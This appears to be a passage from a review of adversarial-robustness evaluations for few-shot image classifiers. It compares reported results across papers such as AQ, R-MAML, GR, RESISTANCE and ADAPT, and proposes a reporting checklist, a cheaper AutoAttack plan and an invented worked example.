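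Duan and colleagues report 45.46%, which is 14.66 points higher than the GR paper's 30.80%, and their smaller test budget can't be the only reason. Dong and colleagues also tested their AQ network at 4/255, where it scored 48.51%. It should score at least that much at 2/255, which is three points more than the network of Duan and colleagues scored at that budget. Using ten attack steps instead of 20 and training at the same budget as the test should both have raised Duan and colleagues' figure, so other differences must have lowered it. They adapted every layer to each task, trained on one-step attacks and stopped after 12 epochs. The papers don't show how much each of these matters.

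### A weak re-implementation

The LCAT paper uses the same attack, budget and MetaOptNet learner as the original AQ paper, yet its AQ model scores 8.91 points lower under attack and 15.27 points lower on clean images. The gap probably comes from differences in training. In the AQ paper, Goldblum and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent for 60 epochs and reduced the learning rate three times. In the LCAT paper, Liu and colleagues used Adam for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times Adam's usual default. They justify Adam with a test in which it beat gradient descent by 1.22 points of robust accuracy, but that test used LCAT with ProtoNet on 1-shot tasks, so it doesn't show that Adam suits AQ with MetaOptNet.

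Longer training helped only some of the models. After 100 epochs, the ProtoNet version of AQ reached 29.13%, higher than the original 27.99%, while the MetaOptNet version fell from 19.17% to 16.78%. The most robust of the three heads is R2-D2 in the original paper but ProtoNet in the re-implementation. R2-D2 is more robust than MetaOptNet in both papers, so that part of the original conclusion is better supported.

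The weak baseline affects LCAT's main claim. Liu and colleagues report that LCAT improves on the previous best MetaOptNet results by 9.7 points on clean images and 2.88 points under attack. The two gains match different LCAT models, each compared with AQ trained on the TRADES loss.

| MetaOptNet model, 50 epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AQ with TRADES | 38.13% | 21.87% |
| LCAT | 47.83% | 21.34% |
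| LCAT with TRADES | 40.21% | 24.75% |
| Original AQ, 60 epochs | 60.71% | 28.08% |

The model with the 9.7-point clean gain is slightly less robust than the baseline, and the model with the 2.88-point robust gain is only 2.08 points better on clean images. The original AQ model has higher clean and robust accuracy than either. LCAT may still improve training under the recipe that Liu and colleagues chose, but the results don't show that it beats a well-trained AQ.

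### AQ against R-MAML

Wang and colleagues report that R-MAML improves on AQ by about 9 points in clean accuracy and 2 points in robust accuracy on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks, using PGD-10 with a test budget of 2/255. R-MAML achieved these gains with an extra contrastive loss, which trains the network to give altered copies of one image similar features. This version scored 38.60% clean and 26.81% robust, against 29.6% and 24.9% for AQ. Without the extra loss, R-MAML's robust accuracy was 23.04%, lower than AQ's.

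The next table compares AQ with this simpler R-MAML. "Lead" is R-MAML's robust accuracy minus AQ's, in percentage points.

| Paper | Dataset, shots | Backbone | Test budget | AQ clean | AQ robust | R-MAML clean | R-MAML robust | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mini-ImageNet, 1 | Four-layer | 2/255 | 29.6 | 24.9 | 40.82 | 23.04 | −1.86 |
| Duan and colleagues | Mini-ImageNet, 1 | Four-layer | 2/255 | 34.69 | 28.08 | 37.16 | 27.87 | −0.21 |
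| Duan and colleagues | Mini-ImageNet, 5 | ResNet-12 | 2/255 | 64.85 | 45.46 | 67.84 | 44.79 | −0.67 |
| Dong and colleagues | Mini-ImageNet, 5 | ResNet-12 | 8/255 | 64.47 | 30.80 | 62.75 | 45.78 | +14.98 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-FS, 5 | Four-layer | 8/255 | 52.32 | 33.96 | 57.18 | 32.62 | −1.34 |
| Duan and colleagues | CIFAR-FS, 5 | Four-layer | 8/255 | 51.40 | 35.08 | 56.09 | 32.67 | −2.41 |
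| Dong and colleagues | CIFAR-FS, 5 | Four-layer | 8/255 | 57.63 | 39.58 | 52.75 | 32.66 | −6.92 |
| Dong and colleagues | CIFAR-FS, 5 | ResNet-12 | 8/255 | 65.78 | 44.01 | 65.61 | 34.77 | −9.24 |

R-MAML leads in only one row. The GR paper also reports it ahead on Mini-ImageNet with the two smaller backbones, but neither of the other papers reports a lead for it there. The R-MAML paper has no 5-shot Mini-ImageNet result to compare with the 45.78%.

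On CIFAR-FS with a four-layer network, R-MAML's robust accuracy is almost the same in all three papers (32.62%, 32.67% and 32.66%), although its clean accuracy and the number of attack steps vary. AQ's robust accuracy ranges from 33.96% to 39.58%, so AQ accounts for most of the disagreement about the gap between the two methods. In the first two papers, AQ adapts a MAML model. Dong and colleagues don't say which learner they used for AQ, and a better head could explain why their figure is higher.

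The 15-point lead on Mini-ImageNet is harder to explain. R-MAML scores 45.78% at 8/255 in the GR paper and 44.79% at 2/255 in Duan and colleagues' tests, with the same type of backbone. Its accuracy should have been much lower under the attack budget that was four times larger. Training at a larger budget may have helped, but the 45.78% also showed signs of a weak attack, since FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD-20 did. The lead shrinks to 10.40 points under AutoAttack, so a weak PGD attack can't fully explain it.

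R-MAML's advantage over AQ in clean accuracy also varies. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, it is 11.22 points in R-MAML's own paper and 2.47 points in the later paper by Duan and colleagues. They attribute R-MAML's high clean accuracy to its loss, which originally gave clean images five times the weight of attacked ones. They weighted the two equally, and R-MAML's clean accuracy was 3.66 points lower than in its own paper. But their AQ model's clean accuracy was also 5.09 points higher than that of the AQ model in R-MAML's paper, which accounts for more than half of the reduction in the gap.

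### Robust transfer learning against meta-learning

Goldblum and colleagues concluded that robust transfer learning, which trains the backbone without episodes, is far less robust than meta-learning with AQ. But the GR paper's transfer baseline, without any of GR's three additions, beats AQ by 16.61 points under the same nominal attack, PGD-20 at 8/255. The table gives both papers' results on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, in per cent.

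| Paper | Backbone | Transfer head | Transfer clean | Transfer robust | AQ clean | AQ robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | – | ProtoNet | 31.14 | 22.31 | 52.04 | 27.99 |
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2's own | R2-D2 | 39.13 | 25.33 | 57.87 | 31.52 |
| Goldblum and colleagues | ResNet-12 | MetaOptNet | 50.23 | 22.45 | 60.71 | 28.08 |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18 | Linear | 59.30 | 27.96 | 59.32 | 32.18 |
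| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18 | Linear, averaged weights | 61.35 | 30.63 | 59.32 | 32.18 |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18 | Calibrated centroid, averaged weights | 61.30 | 33.41 | 59.32 | 32.18 |
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-12 | Class averages | 60.65 | 47.41 | 64.47 | 30.80 |

The choice of backbone is unlikely to explain the 47.41%. The first and third papers both tested a ResNet-12, yet their transfer results differ by 24.96 points. Robust accuracy with a linear head stayed between 27.11% and 32.29% across the five backbones that Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried, which ranged from ResNet-18 to much larger networks.

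**Head.** Dong and colleagues classify by class averages, as ProtoNet does, but the ProtoNet head gave only 22.31% in the original AQ paper. The calibrated centroid of Subramanya and Pirsiavash is a refinement of the same idea. They mix the features z of each support image with the averages b of the m most similar training classes:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z+\sum_{i=1}^{m}b_i\Big)$$

They use m = 2, which gives the support image a third of the weight, and then average the results over the support images of a class. This raised robust accuracy by about 2.5 to 3 points over a linear head. A bad head can lower it by much more. When they instead generated extra clean feature vectors and fitted logistic regression to them, robust accuracy halved to 13.97%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.26 points. None of the heads they tried came close to 47%.

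The original transfer baseline seems to have been poorly trained. Its clean accuracy with ResNet-12 is about 10 points below the later papers' figures, and Goldblum and colleagues mention that they didn't search for good training settings. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained for 250 epochs and Dong and colleagues for 100. On the one large network where Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured training time, transfer took about 90 hours and AQ about 100 on the same type and number of GPUs, so the longer schedule didn't give transfer an unfair amount of computation there. Averaging the weights during training added another 2.67 points of robust accuracy.

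Better training can explain why transfer learning caught up with AQ, but not why it is so far ahead in the GR paper. The two later baselines have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the plain linear version is 19.45 points less robust than the GR paper's baseline. Even with averaged weights and the calibrated centroid, it is still 14 points behind.

The gap also appears in episodic training. In the RESISTANCE paper, Dong and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-FS episodes with a method based on AQ, and another on all the classes. Under AutoAttack on 5-shot tasks, the networks scored 45.65% and 48.81% respectively. Subramanya and Pirsiavash, also using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-FS, report 34.24% for AQ and 31.60% for transfer learning with a linear head under the weaker PGD-20. Both kinds of training therefore score at least 11 points higher in the RESISTANCE paper, despite the stronger attack.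 The RESISTANCE losses include a term for clean images, but a similar change to AQ's loss raised robust accuracy by less than 2 points on CIFAR-FS in the original AQ paper.

This suggests a difference in training details or in the evaluation code. If one team limited the perturbation on normalised images and the other on the original pixels, the real budgets would differ by a factor of about four. AutoAttack would not reveal this, because it would use the same wrong limit. There is no direct evidence of such an error, and if the same code tested both methods, AQ's ordinary-looking 30.80% in the GR paper is evidence against one. To find the cause, an experimenter could test each team's saved network with both teams' attack code. If the GR paper's network still scored about 47% under the other team's attack, training would be the cause, while a fall to about 30% would suggest that the evaluation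 was.

The fairest comparison of transfer learning and episodic training is within a single paper, with the same backbone and similar losses. The ResNet-18 test in the RESISTANCE paper comes close to this. Transfer learning leads by 3.16 points under AutoAttack, while episodic training leads by 2.42 points on clean images. With a ResNet-34, the leads are 3.76 and 2.52 points. In Subramanya and Pirsiavash's Mini-ImageNet tests, AQ beats a linear head by 1.3 to 3.1 points on three backbones but trails it by about 10 points on two DenseNets. Neither approach has a reliable large advantage in robust accuracy, and the original finding that transfer learning is far worse probably reflects a weak baseline.

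### Copied baselines

The matching figures in the GR and RESISTANCE papers, including AQ's 30.80%, are not independent measurements. For AQ, R-MAML and GR, all 72 clean, PGD-20 and CW figures that both papers report are identical to the second decimal. Given the GR paper's intervals of about ±0.40, even one pair of figures from separate random episodes would match that closely only about once in 70 tries. Dong and colleagues must have copied the figures or repeated the tests on the same saved networks and episodes. Either would have been easy, since the two papers share a first author.

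Copying baseline figures saves a great deal of computation and avoids weak re-implementations like the one in the LCAT paper. But it also repeats any errors, possibly including R-MAML's oddly high 33.47% under CW on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet. The new method may also have been tested with different code from the baselines, which could explain part of RESISTANCE's 3.13-point lead over GR under PGD-20 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. The AutoAttack results are new for every method and show a similar lead of 2.93 points, which makes the improvement more credible.

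Some GR results did change between the papers. Both papers tested networks on a dataset they weren't trained on, using PGD at 5 shots. For a GR network trained on Mini-ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-FS, robust accuracy is 52.72% in the GR paper and 45.17% in the RESISTANCE paper. In the opposite direction, it is 40.40% and 33.19%. Both drops exceed 7 points, which is over twice RESISTANCE's lead on Mini-ImageNet, even though the RESISTANCE paper's first author had helped develop GR. The GR paper left out GR's feature purifier in this test, and part of the reason for the drops may be that the later paper used different components.

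Newer episodic studies often add comparisons with newer methods, but these don't resolve the differences among older figures. In 2025, for example, Lee and colleagues compared ANROT-HELANet with TRIDENT and HELA-VFA, two other few-shot methods that represent images as probability distributions.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash report two sets of results for AQ with a ResNet-18 on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet. The first, copied from Wang and colleagues, is 30.04% clean accuracy and 20.05% robust accuracy at 2/255. In their own run, AQ scored 41.48% clean and 20.52% robust at 8/255, so its robust accuracy was slightly higher even though the attack budget was four times as large. Their calibrated centroid beat the copied result at 2/255 by 15.54 points. Part of that lead must come from the weakness of the earlier AQ model, because their own AQ model would score at least 20.52% at 2/255, and probably much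 more.

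## What a good report of few-shot robustness contains

For eight of the twelve AQ results compared in the previous section, the main text of the paper leaves out the backbone or the head. Readers then can't tell how much of a difference between two papers comes from the network rather than the attack. Authors could prevent most of these problems by stating ten things.

### The checklist

| What to state | Why it matters |
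|---|---|
| Which images the attacker may change (queries, support images or both), and what the attacker knows | Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't predict resistance to the other |
| The norm, ε and pixel scale, separately for training and testing | A limit applied to normalised images can be less than a quarter of the stated one |
| The loss, steps, step size, starting point, restarts and stopping rule | Two attacks called PGD-20 can differ in strength by several points |
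| The AutoAttack version, its component attacks and the number of target classes | Authors use the name for two attacks or four, and the default of nine targets fails with five classes |
| Ways, shots and queries per class | They determine both the difficulty of the task and the score of a constant answer |
| The number of episodes and how the interval was computed | The usual interval ignores which images the dataset happens to contain |
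| The number of training runs, with the result of each | Retraining can change the result more than drawing new episodes does |
| The backbone, head, image size and normalisation | Changing the head alone cost AQ 6.84 points |
| Which baselines the authors re-trained, re-tested or copied | A weak re-implementation makes any new method look good |
| Where to find the weights, attack code and list of images in each episode | Others can then run a stronger attack on the same test |

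A good report lists the images in each episode rather than just giving a random seed, because a seed reproduces the episodes only if later code draws its random numbers in the same order. If the report also records whether the model still classified each query correctly under attack, researchers can later make paired comparisons without rerunning the old models.

Full settings help readers even when they reveal a weak test. In their 2019 preprint, Li and colleagues give a formula for the number of PGD steps:

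$$k=\min(255\varepsilon+4,\ 1.25\times 255\varepsilon)$$

This comes to 3.2 steps at their largest test budget, ε = 0.01, and about one step at their smallest, ε = 0.003. Their "PGD" therefore takes far fewer steps than PGD-20, which a reader could not tell from the name.

### General guidance and few-shot tasks

Carlini and colleagues advise authors to begin with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, critics either can't refute a claim of robustness or can refute it trivially. They also ask critics to stay within the stated threat model, so poisoning the support set would not refute a claim of robustness to attacks on query images.

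Few-shot papers have to be more specific about the attacker's knowledge. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can manipulate the queries but has no access to the support set. "No access" could mean that the attacker can't change the support images or can't even see them. Their attack formula uses the support set, so they must mean that the attacker can see the support images but can't change them.

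Could a defender keep the support set secret? Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets, such as fresh random numbers, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. A support set does badly on both counts. Someone with five pictures per class has no others to swap in, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the head. For a query with features z, ProtoNet's probabilities for two classes with averages c₁ and c₂ satisfy

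$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=2z\cdot(c_1-c_2)+\|c_2\|^2-\|c_1\|^2$$

This is linear in z, so an attacker who knows the backbone and sees the probabilities can solve for the unknowns with d + 1 suitable queries, where d is the number of features. The attacker can then predict every later decision between the two classes, so evaluators should assume that a query attacker knows the fitted head.

RobustBench is the kind of shared test that the guidance lacks, but it covers ordinary classifiers. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described it as a common state-of-the-art benchmark. They criticise it for ranking models by AutoAttack at a single budget, and add that AutoAttack's users can't tell how close it came to the worst case or adjust how much computation it uses. A few-shot version would also have to standardise the episodes and the code that adapts the model to each one.

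The benchmark by Luo and colleagues does this for clean accuracy. They fix the random seed, so every method receives the same sequence of tasks and the same batches within each task. They also left out several of the 11 datasets common in CLIP studies, including Caltech101, pets and food, which are too easy for modern models, and cars, which has many wrong labels. Wrong labels are a problem with or without an attack, but a robustness benchmark might keep the three easy datasets, since FAP scores only 41.00% on pets under attack at 1/255.

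### The cost of attacking 150,000 queries

Suppose a 5-way classifier gets 65% of 150,000 clean queries right, and 50% after the first attack in AutoAttack, with the remaining attacks causing few further errors. GR's results on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet are similar. The table gives estimates of the computation for one trained network at one budget. "Other passes" are runs of the classifier without a gradient.

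| Attack | Queries attacked | Gradients per query | Total gradients | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, one start | 97,500 | up to 20 | 2 million | 0 |
| PGD-20, 20 starts | 97,500 | up to 400 | 39 million | 0 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 97,500 | 100 | 10 million | 0 |
| APGD, four targets | 75,000 | 400 | 30 million | 0 |
| FAB, four targets | 75,000 | 400 | 30 million | 30 million |
| Square Attack | 75,000 | 0 | 0 | 375 million |
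| AutoAttack in total | – | – | 70 million | 405 million |

The figures for FAB use the measured counts in *Less is more*, which imply about three passes per step, two of them for the gradient. In the same study, AutoAttack on one graphics card took 548 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a small ResNet and 2,449 seconds with a much larger one. At those rates, 150,000 images would take 23 and 102 hours, respectively. Few-shot tests need fewer targets, but Mini-ImageNet images are larger, and a separate head for each episode makes it harder to use large batches.

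Running only the two APGD attacks takes about 15% of the passes in the estimate above, but it can overstate robust accuracy. One model that relied on misleading gradients had a robust accuracy of 24.4% after the two APGD attacks and 13.5% after all four. For three robust models under the ℓ∞ norm, adding FAB and Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but an experimenter doesn't know in advance whether a new defence will behave like these three or like the first.

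### A cheaper plan

Running every attack on fewer queries is safer. With five queries per class, Mini-ImageNet has enough test images for 240 5-way 5-shot episodes without repeating an image, and each of its 20 test classes appears in 60 of them. AutoAttack needs about 2.8 million gradients and 16 million other passes per network to attack the resulting 6,000 queries. Attacking six networks this way would take less than a quarter of the computation needed to attack one network on 150,000 queries.

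This makes the interval wider. For GR, it would be ±1.54 points by the earlier estimate, compared with the published ±0.40, though the wider interval also covers the choice of images. Pairing recovers some of the precision. If two methods' accuracies had the correlation of 0.675 that Lafargue and colleagues measured, the interval for their difference would be about ±1.24 points. That is narrow enough to confirm a lead like RESISTANCE's 2.93 points over GR, but not GR's 1.09 points over DFSL.

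PGD-20 is still useful for screening. It gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can rule out a method but can't show that the method is robust. An experimenter could use PGD on the validation classes to compare training settings and drop weak candidates, then run AutoAttack once on the test classes for the remaining methods.

This plan is trustworthy only if the experimenters choose the 240 episodes before seeing any results, use them for every method, and report how many candidates they screened. They also can't compare their own method's accuracy under PGD with a baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack, or the reverse.

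### A worked example

A hypothetical study illustrates a complete report. It compares a baseline trained adversarially on all the training classes with a new method that adds a penalty to the same training.

| Item | Entry in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Changes queries only; knows the weights, support images and fitted head |
| Budget | ℓ∞; 8/255 in training; 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 in testing, all on pixels before normalisation |
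| PGD | Cross-entropy, 20 steps of 2/255, one random start; stops at the first error |
| AutoAttack | Standard version; all four attacks, with four target classes in both targeted attacks |
| Tasks | Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot, five queries per class; a constant answer scores 20% |
| Episodes | 240 without repeated images; 95% interval from paired differences between episodes |
| Training runs | Three per method, all reported |
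| Network | ResNet-12 with class averages, 84×84 images, normalisation as the first layer, fixed batch statistics |
| Baselines | Re-trained with the same number of epochs and the same effort at tuning |
| Release | All weights, attack code, image lists and the result for each query |

The results table gives averages over the training runs and includes an ordinarily trained network to show that the attacks work. All figures are invented percentages.

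| Method | Clean | PGD-20, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Baseline | 63.9 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 44.2 | 36.1 |
| New method | 62.7 | 50.4 | 54.6 | 47.7 | 40.3 |

At 8/255, the baseline's three runs score 44.1%, 45.0% and 43.6% under AutoAttack, and the new method's score 48.0%, 46.9% and 48.3%. With three runs each and a pooled standard deviation s of 0.72 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the averages is

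$$3.5\pm 2.78\,s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}}=3.5\pm1.6$$

The factor 2.78 comes from the t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only three runs. The paired interval over episodes is ±1.2 points. If the two errors are treated as independent, the combined interval is roughly ±2 points.

The table supports this claim: "On 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks with query attacks of up to 8/255, the new method's AutoAttack accuracy is 3.5 ± 2 points higher than that of our re-trained baseline." If the uncertainty is similar at 4/255, the 1.6-point lead there is too small to claim. The table also doesn't show that true robust accuracy is 3.5 points higher, because AutoAttack may overestimate it more for one method than for the other.

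### Single-number summaries

A table with five accuracies per method doesn't produce a ranking by itself, so some authors combine them. Li and colleagues borrowed a formula from information retrieval:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\mathrm{CA}\cdot\mathrm{RA}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{CA}+\mathrm{RA}}$$

The Fβ score is a weighted harmonic mean of clean accuracy (CA) and robust accuracy (RA). The paper sets β to 0.5, which gives clean accuracy a weight of 4/5, because unaltered images are more common in practice. The choice of β can change which method scores higher, as it does for two older defences in the paper's 5-shot Mini-ImageNet test with FGSM at ε = 0.003. The paper reports F₀.₅, and the other two scores can be calculated from the formula.

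| Method | Clean | Robust | F₀.₅ | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDA-ℓ2 | 67.46 | 55.11 | 64.56 | 60.66 | 57.20 |
| ALP | 66.31 | 56.51 | 64.08 | 61.02 | 58.23 |

ATDA-ℓ2 wins with β = 0.5, although ALP is more robust, and ALP wins with β = 1 or 2.

The 4/5 weight in F₀.₅ is applied in a harmonic mean, so the score isn't the accuracy users would experience if an attacker altered one image in five. At ε = 0.01, an undefended learner scores 70.84% clean and 5.57% under attack, and the method Li and colleagues propose scores 67.27% and 37.34%. With one image in five altered, the two would classify 57.8% and 61.3% of all images correctly, a gap of 3.5 points. Their F₀.₅ scores are 21.18 and 57.97, a gap of almost 37, because a very low value pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. That may be what a security team wants.

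*Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ADAPT, a prompt-learning method for CLIP, and tests it on the classes it trained on (base) and on new ones. ADAPT trains extra "decoy" prompts to pick up features that work only on the base classes, and steers the main prompt away from those features. The main score, H_b, is the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy on both groups of classes. The table gives averages over 11 datasets, with PGD-100 at 4/255 as the attack. TeCoA is an adversarially trained CLIP model not adapted to these datasets, and ADAPT-M is a version of ADAPT that also trains visual prompts.

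| Method | Robust, base | Robust, new | Clean, base | Clean, new | H_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 14.62 | 16.14 | 44.51 | 42.16 | 22.66 |
| APT | 27.40 | 10.96 | 58.62 | 30.13 | 22.47 |
| ADAPT | 27.48 | 15.65 | 60.04 | 38.98 | 28.05 |
| ADAPT-M | 28.52 | 17.76 | 56.82 | 41.39 | 30.05 |

TeCoA and APT have almost the same H_b but suit different users, because APT is nearly twice as robust on base classes and TeCoA is better on new ones. ADAPT is meant to improve robustness on new classes, and it does improve on APT there. But it trails TeCoA on new classes with and without an attack, so its 5.39-point lead in H_b comes entirely from the base classes.

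The smallest accuracy has the most influence on a harmonic mean, because the effect of a small gain in one accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of that accuracy. For APT, an extra point of robust accuracy on new classes raises H_b about 29 times as much as an extra point of clean accuracy on base classes.

A second score, H_a, averages six figures over ten datasets in the same way. Three of the six are accuracies on new classes under PGD, CW and AutoAttack, so H_a includes robustness on new classes three times and on base classes once. ADAPT scores 19.56 on H_a and TeCoA scores 17.86. On new classes, however, TeCoA beats ADAPT under all three attacks (13.18% to 12.59% under AutoAttack), although Chen and colleagues conclude that their methods outperform the baselines under all attacks. ADAPT-M beats TeCoA on new classes under all three, by 0.61 points under AutoAttack.

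Scionis and colleagues combine results over many budgets instead. Their index is the area under a model's robustness curve divided by the area for a hypothetical model that, on each image, matches whichever model in the comparison resists attack best. Adding a strong model can therefore lower the scores of all the others, so scores from papers that compare different sets of models aren't comparable.

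Any of these summaries is harmless if the paper also reports the accuracies used to compute it. If a paper needs one headline number, a harmonic mean is harder to interpret than the average accuracy when a stated share of images is attacked.

### Three recent papers against the checklist

The next table shows which of these items appear in two recent papers on few-shot robustness, ANROT-HELANet (2025) and ADAPT (2026), and in the 2026 benchmark by Luo and colleagues. The benchmark measures only clean accuracy, so the items about attacks don't apply to it.

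| Item | Lee and colleagues (ANROT-HELANet) | Chen and colleagues (ADAPT) | Luo and colleagues (benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | Unclear | Test images | – |
| Norm, budget and scale | ε from 0.05 to 0.30; norm and scale missing | ℓ∞, 1/255 and 4/255 | – |
| Attack settings | One-step FGSM; loss missing | PGD-100, step size ε/4, random start | – |
| AutoAttack | Not used | All four attacks, one restart each, default settings | – |
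| Classes and shots | 5-way, 1 and 5 shots | Every class in a dataset; 1, 4 or 16 shots | 2 to 15 classes, at most 10 images each |
| Episodes and intervals | Number of test episodes missing; "±" unexplained | No intervals in the main tables | 600 tasks per dataset, 95% intervals |
| Training runs | Missing | Missing from the main text and the list of settings | – |
| Backbone | ResNet-12 | ViT-B/32 | Ten pretrained models |
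| Baselines | Clean accuracy only | Run with their original settings | Run on identical tasks |
| Release | Code | Code | Benchmark |

Chen and colleagues describe their attacks well enough for another team to repeat most of them, and they include an attack designed around ADAPT's decoy prompts. The main weakness is that they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so a reader can't judge whether ADAPT-M's 0.61-point lead over TeCoA under AutoAttack is real.

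The omissions in the ANROT-HELANet paper are more serious because they leave the meaning of its main robustness result unclear. Lee and colleagues report 88.1% accuracy at ε = 0.05 both with and without adversarial training, but they also give 88.1% as the accuracy without any perturbation. The network without adversarial training falls to 50.5% at ε = 0.10. An attack half that size is unlikely to have had no effect, so the row labelled 0.05 probably contains clean accuracy. The adversarially trained model's 88.1% may be clean accuracy too, since Lee and colleagues used ε = 0.05 in training for their main results. Stating the training and test budgets separately would have made this clear.

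Papers that report most of the checklist items can still contain contradictions, such as those in the p-values of Luo and colleagues and the AutoAttack averages for ER-APT. A completed checklist makes contradictions easier to find, but readers would need the released code and per-image results to trace their cause.
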